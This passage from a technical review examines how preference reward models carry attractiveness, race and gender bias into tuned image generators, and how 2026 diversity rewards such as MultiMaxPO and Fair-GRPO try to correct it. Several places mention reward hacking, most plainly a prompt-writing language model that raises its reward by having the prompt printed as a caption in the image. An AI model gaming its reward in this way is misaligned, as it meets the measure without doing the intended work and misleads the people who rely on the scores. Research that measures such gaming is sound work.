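| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that KL penalties as weak as those in common use tend to favour a single kind of output. They experimented on language models and models of chemical structures, but the formula is the same for image diffusion models.

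If the base model is already skewed, the factor multiplies the existing odds. A model that draws 70% men ends up at 86% if the gap favours men and $d/b=1$.

Most runs stop before they reach this optimum. In *DiverseGRPO*'s equation for the speed of collapse, training for time $t$ multiplies the odds by $\exp(dt)$, which is the same pattern. For two groups, stopping at time $t$ therefore has the same effect as a penalty of strength $1/t$.

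### Attractive faces in human judgements

Some of the bias in reward models may come from the people whose choices they learn to predict. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four and told them that AI had generated every face, although half were real photographs. The participants then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

The analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, so faults in generated images could not affect it. Participants tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. This happened whether the instructions asked about image quality ($p=0.0018$) or aesthetic preference ($p=0.0006$), and the effect was stronger when they asked about aesthetic preference ($p=0.028$). The main weakness is that participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so ranking a face highly may have led them to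 rate it as more attractive.

Mannering and colleagues also used the answers to simulate a public leaderboard, which ranks generators by how often people choose their images. When the generated faces had an average attractiveness of 68 and the real photographs 34, the generated faces led by about 124 rating points, equivalent to winning two comparisons in three. The real faces led by about 12 points when they were slightly more attractive. They selected these pairings to show that leaderboards could be vulnerable, and didn't measure how distorted any actual leaderboard is.

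The evidence on gender in human choices is weaker. Cai and colleagues searched the data behind HPS v2 and PickScore for pairs in which one image showed a man and the other a woman, and sorted them by activity, such as baking or fishing. In the HPS v2 data, people chose the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, the data behind PickScore, they chose the woman more often for 11 of 18. Fair coin tosses would give results at least that lopsided in the same direction about 4% and 24% of the time, so the second result could easily be chance. The study also reports a strong preference for White people, who made up 43% of one dataset and 40% of the other, but those figures may only reflect who was in the pictures.

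In the human votes in *BAFIS*, by contrast, FLUX.1-dev's skew towards women's faces with English prompts did not improve its ranking. However, voters compared whole generators, so differences in image quality could hide an effect of gender.

### Whom the reward models score higher

Mannering and colleagues next tested the reward models. They took 100 photographs of faces and used a diffusion-based editor to change 40 attributes, such as hair colour, age or nose shape, one at a time. They made each edit at four strengths, which gave 16,000 images. They then measured how closely each reward model's score followed the strength of the edit.

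Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with score in four of the five preference models: HPS v2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPS v3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49, tied with a pointy nose). It ranked fourth for ImageReward, at 0.30. This pattern did not appear in CLIP, the starting point for several of these models, or in a beauty scorer that was not trained on choices between generated images. This suggests that training on human preferences introduced the pattern.

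When a language model wrote a detailed caption for each image, the correlation usually fell, but it disappeared only for ImageReward. This check was needed because a vague caption might leave the reward model with little except attractiveness to score. On two sets of unedited photographs, HPS v3 scores had a moderate correlation of 0.35 with human labels of attractiveness, which would account for about 12% of the variation in scores. Unedited photographs were used because the editor might change more than it should, since making a face "attractive" could also make it younger or the image cleaner.

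ImageReward's instructions to annotators put less emphasis on personal taste, which may explain why its scores are less strongly linked to attractiveness. But it did poorly in tests for racial bias by Abdel Magid and colleagues. They used three collections of matched images that differ mainly in the person's race or gender, scored each matched set with prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person" or the name of an occupation, and estimated how much race and gender changed the score.

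ImageReward and HPS generally ranked images of White people highest and those of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was an insult. CLIP generally ranked images of Black people last. VQAScore, which measures how likely a vision-language model is to answer "yes" when asked if a picture shows what the prompt describes, ranked images of White people highest for positive prompts and much lower for negative ones. ImageReward's ranking may explain why the Pinterest group found in 2024 that training on ImageReward alone narrowed the range of skin tones.

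Gender affected scores most when the prompt named an occupation. On average, occupations accounted for about 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps. The gaps correlated with women's share of each job in US labour statistics, with faces of the majority gender generally scoring higher. However, men's faces also scored higher in a substantial number of jobs where women are the majority, while women's faces never scored higher in jobs where men are the majority. The effect was weaker in images that showed a uniform or a workplace, which gave the scorer something else to match with the prompt.

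The link with employment suggests that bias from web images can enter training twice, first through the image model and again through reward models that started from CLIP, which was also trained on web images.

Matched images are an imperfect test, as Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge. The pictures in a set may also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, and some of the prompts are unlike those the reward models were trained on. Results can evidently depend a good deal on the choice of images, so it would be wrong to describe a reward model as favouring one group everywhere. When Cai and colleagues had FLUX draw people from seven ethnic groups doing 42 activities, HPS v2.0 gave White people the lowest average score.

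The reward models in that test also differed widely on gender. With a prompt that said only "person", HPS v2.0 scored men on average 0.60 standard deviations higher than women. HPS v2.1 scored women 0.10 higher and PickScore 0.12 higher, but neither gap differed significantly from CLIP's gap of 0.07 in favour of women.

Many earlier experiments took their beauty scores from the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which has a similar problem. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) found that the predictor's scores reflect "imperial, realist, and male aesthetic sensibilities".

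### Following the score by changing the noise

Scoring tests don't show how much a bias would change generated images. Two of the studies examined this with *ReNO* (2024), a method for generators that make an image in a single step. It adjusts the starting noise and leaves the model's weights unchanged. At each iteration, it generates an image, calculates which small change to the noise would raise the reward, and makes that change.

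Abdel Magid and colleagues used this method to test whether a higher score would change a person's perceived race. They first searched for starting noise that made a generator draw, for example, a Black woman for the prompt "photo of a doctor", and then optimised that noise for 100 iterations. They repeated this with three generators, 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders. The table shows how many of the images that began as non-White ended as White:

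| Reward | Non-White images that became White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

Images that began as White nearly always stayed White. More than 39% of the images of women became images of men with ImageReward, and more than 26% did with CLIP.

Fragile starting noise is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The researchers had to search for this noise because the generators seldom drew non-White people unprompted, so almost any change might have returned the image to the generator's usual choice. But when they ran the optimisation in reverse, to lower the score, the non-White images mostly stayed non-White.

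Like Bianchi and colleagues, the researchers gave each image the label of the nearest CLIP average. HPS is also a version of CLIP, so the scorer and the labelling method may share some errors, which adds some uncertainty to the results.

A second experiment tested for sexualised images, using prompts that described ordinary scenes, such as a woman eating a pizza or a man holding a book. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The area of exposed skin also grew 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Such classifiers may flag women's bodies too readily, but the study compared images before and after optimisation and measured skin exposure separately. Part of the cause may be that PickScore was trained on the choices of anonymous users who typed whatever prompts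 they liked.

Mannering and colleagues used the method to test whether the reward could override an explicit request. They used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and rated the images' attractiveness out of 1 with a network trained on human ratings. After 20 iterations with HPS v2.1, the average rating rose from 0.15 to 0.87 for PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 for SDXL-Turbo. HPS v2.1 was supposed to improve the match to the prompt, but it made the match worse. In a further test on 300 faces, 61 changed from male to female and three from female to male, and nearly all the changes in apparent age were towards youth.

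These results show the direction in which the reward changes an image, but not what share of a tuned model's images would change. Noise optimisation raises the score of each image separately, so a small but consistent advantage can eventually change almost every image. Training the weights changes the model's whole distribution of images, and a KL penalty or early stopping can limit that change.

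### Models tuned with rewards

In other experiments, Cai and colleagues and Mannering and colleagues trained the weights. Cai and colleagues trained a separate copy of a video generator with each reward for 200 updates, by following the gradient of the reward. Each copy then made ten videos for each of 294 prompts, such as "An East Asian person is baking cookies". Three vision-language models labelled the main character by majority vote, and their gender labels correlated at 0.89 with human labels on a sample of 400 videos.

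The table also includes two reward models that Cai and colleagues built to be biased. They labelled the man as the winner in 2.94 million pairs of images for one model, and the woman for the other. A positive gap means men scored higher.

| Reward | Gap between men's and women's scores, in standard deviations | Men in the tuned model's videos |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 90% |
| HPS v2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
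| HPS v2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to score men higher | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to score women higher | −0.74 | 65% |

In every case, the share of men moved in the direction of the gap. Because the training setup was the same each time, the differences between the tuned models must come mainly from the rewards. This is the clearest evidence that the choice of reward model can change who appears in a tuned model's images.

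The size of the gap is a poor predictor of the size of the change. HPS v2.1 had a much smaller gap than the reward built to score women higher, but training on it reduced the share of men slightly more. If each change followed the formula $\exp(d/b)$, the implied $b$ would range from about 0.06 for HPS v2.1 to 0.9 for the reward built to score men higher. The formula is not expected to hold exactly here, because this training has no explicit KL penalty and uses raw scores, whose scale differs between reward models.

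PickScore's results for separate ethnic groups are harder to explain. It scored Indian men higher than Indian women, yet the tuned model's shift towards women was largest for Indian people. It scored Latina women well above Latino men, yet the shift was smallest for Latino people. A direct preference for one gender therefore probably doesn't fully explain the shift. Attractiveness may be part of the explanation, because PickScore and HPS v2.1 scores were the most strongly linked to attractiveness in the face-editing test, and images optimised for HPS v2.1 became more feminine.

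Video models that had already been released fit the pattern less well. T2V-Turbo, which its developers tuned with HPS v2.1 and two video scorers, generated 92% men, compared with 88% for its base model. HPS v2.1 alone had shifted Cai and colleagues' own model strongly toward women. The additional scorers or other details of training may explain the difference.

Tuning with HPS v2.0, HPS v2.1 or PickScore did not significantly change Cai and colleagues' index of ethnic diversity. When the prompt said only "a person", HPS v2.0 seemed to reduce the over-representation of White people from 0.64 to 0.37, but their share of the characters probably changed little. Cai and colleagues define over-representation as a group's share minus one-seventh, so no group could score below −0.14, yet their table contains values as low as −0.43. The values do fit a baseline of one divided by the number of groups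 that appeared at all. If that was the baseline, White people made up 89% of the characters before tuning, and 87% after tuning with HPS v2.0, 93% with HPS v2.1 and 88% with PickScore.

Mannering and colleagues used AlignProp to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPS v2.1 reward model, and DRaFT to tune a small model that generates only faces on PickScore. In both, predicted attractiveness rose over three passes through the training data. With the same starting noise, the small model's faces also became younger and more feminine after tuning, and non-White faces often became White. The version of DRaFT they used trains only the last denoising step, so the change probably reached the early steps through the weights that all steps share.

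All of these experiments used the gradient of the reward, so they don't show how DDPO or GRPO would behave with the same reward models. The 2024 Pinterest experiment is more direct evidence for policy-gradient training. The question matters in practice because at least ten of the 18 open-weight models on the LMArena text-to-image leaderboard had received some form of preference tuning by August 2026.

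### Correcting the score

The easiest remedy is to change the instructions for annotators. In Mannering and colleagues' study, asking about image quality instead of aesthetic preference reduced the effect of attractiveness but did not remove it. Choosing a different reward model also has risks. ImageReward had the weakest link with attractiveness, but it turned three-quarters of the images of non-White people into images of White people.

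Mannering and colleagues also corrected the scores of existing reward models. They wanted attractiveness to affect the score only when the prompt asks for it. For other prompts, the corrected score is

$$\hat S=S+\beta_0A+\beta_1$$

where $S$ is the original score and $A$ is the attractiveness that a separate network predicts. They chose $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to minimise

$$\lVert S-\hat S\rVert^2+\lambda\,I(A;\hat S)$$

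The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. For each of five image generators, the correction was fitted on 1,000 images and tested on another 9,000. For HPS v3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across all 20 combinations of reward model and generator, the correlation after correction was between −0.01 and 0.11.

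Even a partial correction could help considerably, because the odds of drawing the favoured group depend exponentially on the gap. If $d/b=3$, a model that started with an even split will draw the favoured group 95% of the time. Reducing the gap by the same proportion as that correlation would lower this to about 69%. But Mannering and colleagues did not train an image model on the corrected scores. Training could also exploit errors in the attractiveness predictor, which classified only 81% of test photographs correctly.

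Removing bias from the score would still leave the base model's bias in place, so Cai and colleagues deliberately used a reward that scored women higher to correct a model that drew mostly men. This reduced men's share from 90% to 65%, but the same advantage for women cannot suit every prompt. Multiplying the odds of drawing a woman by nine would give an even split on a prompt that produces 90% men, but 90% women on a prompt that already produces an even split.

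## 2026: rewards for a varied and balanced set of images

A reward that scores one image at a time can't measure balance, because no single portrait can represent every group. The Pinterest group's 2024 parity reward scored whole batches, but it gave all 16 images in a batch the same score. Two methods from 2026 instead reward each image for what it adds to the others.

### Credit for the best example of each category

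Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, introduced a method called MultiMaxPO. It takes a set of $k$ images from one prompt and gives each image $x_i$ a score $r_d(x_i)$ between 0 and 1 for every category $d$. The score of the set is

$$G=\sum_{d}\max_{i}\,r_d(x_i)$$

The set's score is found by taking the highest score any image gets in each category, then adding these up. An image's scores for mutually exclusive categories add up to 1, so if they were added first, every image would have the same total and the reward would provide no training signal.

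An image's credit is the amount by which the set's score would fall without it. Here is an invented example with three portraits:

| | White | Black | Asian | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Image 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Image 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Best in the set | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | |

Image 1 is the best example of a White person, but image 2 could almost replace it, so image 1 gets a reward of only $0.8-0.6=0.2$. Image 3 is the only good example of a Black person, so it gets $0.6-0.1=0.5$. Image 2 gets 0.1 for the Asian category, even though its highest score is for White.

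In the main experiments, Onoda and colleagues generated 16 images per prompt and used $k=5$ for five categories of perceived race. They compared each image with the best of four others, averaged the result over every possible choice of the four, and subtracted a baseline. Averaging gives second-best examples some credit. If every image belonged clearly to one category, the only image in a category would receive 1 before the baseline was subtracted, each of two images would receive 0.73, and each of ten would receive 0.01. They then divided the credits for each category by their standard deviation and added up each image's results. The total replaces Flow-GRPO's group advantage, so it still applies equally to all of an image's denoising steps.

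### Why rare categories gain most

Suppose again that every image belongs clearly to one category, and that the model draws a given category with probability $q$. The chance that a set of $k$ independent images includes it is

$$1-(1-q)^k,\qquad\text{with slope}\quad k(1-q)^{k-1}$$

With $k=5$, a category with $q=0.05$ appears in 23% of sets, and the slope is $5\times0.95^4\approx4.07$. A category with $q=0.5$ appears in 97% of sets, and the slope is $5\times0.5^4\approx0.31$. Raising $q$ by one percentage point adds about four points to the rare category's chance of appearing and about 0.3 points to the common one's.

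Moving probability from a common category to a rare one raises the set's average score until all the slopes are equal. The unique optimum is an even split if the categories are mutually exclusive and count equally, $k$ is at least 2, and there is no KL penalty. With $k=1$, every mixture has the same average score.

Giving the categories different weights changes the best split between them, but the effect is smaller for larger sets. With two categories weighted 3 to 1, the best split is 75% to 25% at $k=2$ but only 57% to 43% at $k=5$. Onoda and colleagues tried unequal weights only in a toy problem.

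### Counting labels

Fair-GRPO, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, introduced slightly earlier, gives credit by counting. A classifier sorts 20 images from one prompt by perceived gender, age group and race. If $n$ of the $N$ images are in a category, each of them gets

$$\log\frac{N-n}{n}$$

minus the average of this quantity over all the categories, with the result limited to between −5 and 5. With 14 men and six women, each picture of a man gets −0.85 and each picture of a woman +0.85. An image's reward is the sum over the three attributes. For a target share $p$ other than an even split, Chen and colleagues propose $\log(Np/n)$ instead, which is simpler to set than MultiMaxPO's weights, but they tested only even splits.

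The fairness index runs from 0 to 1. It combines how balanced the images are for neutral prompts with how balanced they are for the most skewed prompts among those that add a word such as "successful" or "poor". Both parts are needed, since SDXL was the most balanced of eight generators on neutral prompts, at 0.82, but scored only 0.29 on the second part. Fair-GRPO raised the index from 0.52 to 0.68 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from 0.66 to 0.79 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with little change in scores for prompt match or beauty.

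Chen and colleagues cite the steady rise of the index during training as evidence that the model was not exploiting the reward. That is weak evidence, because the same classifier provides both the reward and the index.

### The Fairness Score and the results

Onoda and colleagues used the Fairness Score, which compares the share $p_d$ of each of $D$ categories with an even split:

$$F=1-\frac{\sum_d|p_d-1/D|}{2(1-1/D)}$$

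It is 0 if all the images are in one category and 1 if the categories are equally common. They trained on prompts for an unspecified person and tested on 200 occupations, with 16 images each. CLIP provided the training reward. A vision-language model and FairFace, a separate face classifier, gave independent checks. The table shows results for perceived race on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Method | $F$, CLIP | $F$, vision-language model | $F$, FairFace | PickScore | Beauty | Match to the prompt |
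|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.494 | 0.784 | 5.42 | 0.222 |
| Weak Guidance (no training) | 0.613 | 0.612 | 0.738 | 0.733 | 5.51 | 0.156 |
| Counting, as in Fair-GRPO | 0.479 | 0.385 | 0.561 | 0.784 | 5.43 | 0.222 |
| MultiMaxPO | 0.659 | 0.644 | 0.771 | 0.793 | 5.56 | 0.225 |

Weak Guidance, which changes only how the model samples, came fairly close in balance but made the images match their prompts much less closely. MultiMaxPO slightly improved all three quality measures.

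A second test used the ten combinations of race and gender. Across both tests and all three evaluators, MultiMaxPO raised the Fairness Score by 0.22 to 0.36. On FLUX.1-dev, the gains were 0.07 to 0.19, with PickScore almost unchanged at 0.803 to 0.805. Each FLUX.1-dev update used an eighth as many images, which may explain the smaller gains. No people rated the images in either case.

The comparison may be partly unfair to the counting method. In the version that Onoda and colleagues tested, a tiny constant replaces a count of zero, which gives an empty category a value of about 16.6. If the 16 images fall into the five categories as 10, 4, 2, 0 and 0, the two empty categories raise the average to about 7. Every image then falls below the limit of −5, so all get the same reward. Such batches could be common, because FairFace detected an average of only 3.3 of the five categories in the base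 model's batches of 16.

This can't account for the whole gap. Onoda and colleagues also tried soft counts, which are never zero, and the FairFace result was no better. Unlike the soft version, MultiMaxPO both normalises each category separately and compares images within sets, and no experiment separates their effects. Separate normalisation is not enough by itself, since it reached only 0.521 with $k=1$.

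### Balance within one occupation

The Fairness Score pools images from all 200 occupations. A model that drew only men as engineers and only women as nurses could therefore get a perfect score for gender.

The results for race suggest that the pooled figures overstate the variety within each occupation. FairFace classified 27% of one tuned model's images as White, 8% as Black, 19% as Asian, 14% as Indian and 31% as Latino, compared with 57%, 3%, 10%, 6% and 24% for the base model. If every occupation had the tuned model's overall mixture, about 65% of the batches of 16 would include all five categories. The actual figure was 19%, up from 9% for the base model and just above the 17% for counting. The mixtures must therefore still differ considerably between occupations. Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that the gains within each prompt are smaller than the pooled gains, so someone who asks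 only for pictures of an underwriter will notice less improvement than the headline score implies.

### New prompts and an imperfect scorer

The test prompts began with the same words as the training prompts, "a photo of the face of". MultiMaxPO raised the FairFace result by 0.28 with this wording, but by only 0.11 to 0.12 with three others, such as "a portrait of".

Gender balance on FLUX.1-dev did not carry over from the training prompts to the occupations. The base model drew 91% women for a sample of the training prompts but 65% men for the occupations. After training, more of the training prompts produced both men and women, but the share of men in the occupations stayed at 65% with MultiMaxPO and rose to 71% with counting. When Onoda and colleagues trained on a different set of occupations instead, the Fairness Score for gender rose from 0.705 to 0.795. Training seems to shift the model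 in a particular direction more than it teaches balance in general, so the training prompts need to be skewed in the same way as the prompts people will use.

The CLIP scorer also misclassifies faces. On a test set of real photographs, it labelled 212 of 500 White faces as Latino. During training, a picture of a White person could therefore earn credit for the Latino category, which ended up as the largest. When Onoda and colleagues counted only images on which all three evaluators agreed, the Fairness Score still rose from 0.284 to 0.695, so most of the overall gain is probably real. But the evaluators all agreed on only 14 to 26% of the images that FairFace classified as Indian or Latino, so the gains for those two groups are the least certain. The results also show a mild sign of reward hacking. As $k$ increased from 5 to 13, the Fairness Score rose from 0.664 to 0.703 by CLIP's labels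 but fell from 0.773 to 0.759 by FairFace's.

Both methods also need categories fixed in advance. MultiMaxPO's experiments left out Middle Eastern, Indigenous and mixed-race people, and Fair-GRPO puts Middle Eastern and Latino people together under "Others". Fair-GRPO balances each attribute separately, so a model could satisfy it with equal numbers of men and women even if all the elderly people were men. MultiMaxPO can treat each combination as a category, but five races, two genders and three age groups would make 30 combinations, more than the 16 images it generates per prompt. MultiMaxPO also can't reward images of a group that the base model never generates.

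### Variety without fixed categories

Other rewards favour images that look different from the rest of their group. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu and colleagues sort the $N$ images generated for a prompt into clusters by visual similarity and add a bonus of $\sqrt{N/n}$ for each image in a cluster of $n$. In a group of 16, an image alone in its cluster gets a bonus of 4, and an image in a cluster of nine gets 1.33. They also keep the early denoising steps closer to the base model and leave the late steps unconstrained. At similar quality, the images were 14 to 19% more varied than with Flow-GRPO, according to the same similarity measure used to set the bonus.

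*Beyond the Dirac Delta* introduces DRIFT, which rewards each image for its average difference from the others in its group and caps the bonus, because a broken image also looks unusual. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with PickScore as the reward, ordinary GRPO reduced the Vendi score from 79.0 to 36.9, while DRIFT reached 44.9 with a higher PickScore. DRIFT therefore recovered about a fifth of the lost variety by Vendi score, but about half by the similarity measure used in training, so an independent measure matters here too. By the paper's own formula, the bonus adds up to the variety of the finished images, so it changes which model is best, although the paper states that it does not.

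These bonuses can preserve variety without correcting a skew. An unusual camera angle can earn as much as an under-represented group.

*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) divides each reward by the number of similar images in the group, so two near-identical images each get about half the reward. The aim is for the model to generate each kind of image in proportion to its reward, so that a kind scoring 10% higher than another becomes only 10% more common instead of replacing it. In a toy task with four equally good regions, GRPO ended up with all its results in one region, while the new method put 24 to 26% in each. For images, the researchers applied the method only to a language model that rewrites prompts and did not change the image model.

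*T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026) also trains a language model to write prompts, but lets the user say what should vary, such as dog breeds or "people's ethnicity". The model writes four prompts at once, and the reward is the Vendi score of the four resulting images along the requested dimension, with penalties for drifting from the original prompt. One score for the whole set works well here because all four prompts come from a single output, so credit need not be divided among the images. Variety along the requested dimension averaged 2.3 times that of ordinary sampling, while the match to the prompt fell by less than 2%. Human raters found the sets more varied than those from competing methods in 64 to 96% of comparisons. Without a penalty based on human preference, the language model could raise its reward by having the original prompt printed as a caption in the image.

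This reward encourages variety among the images without targeting particular proportions. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) also lets the user set the proportions, and a language model then writes separate prompts for each group. Both approaches work with image models whose weights are not public, but the model's own bias remains for anyone who doesn't use them.
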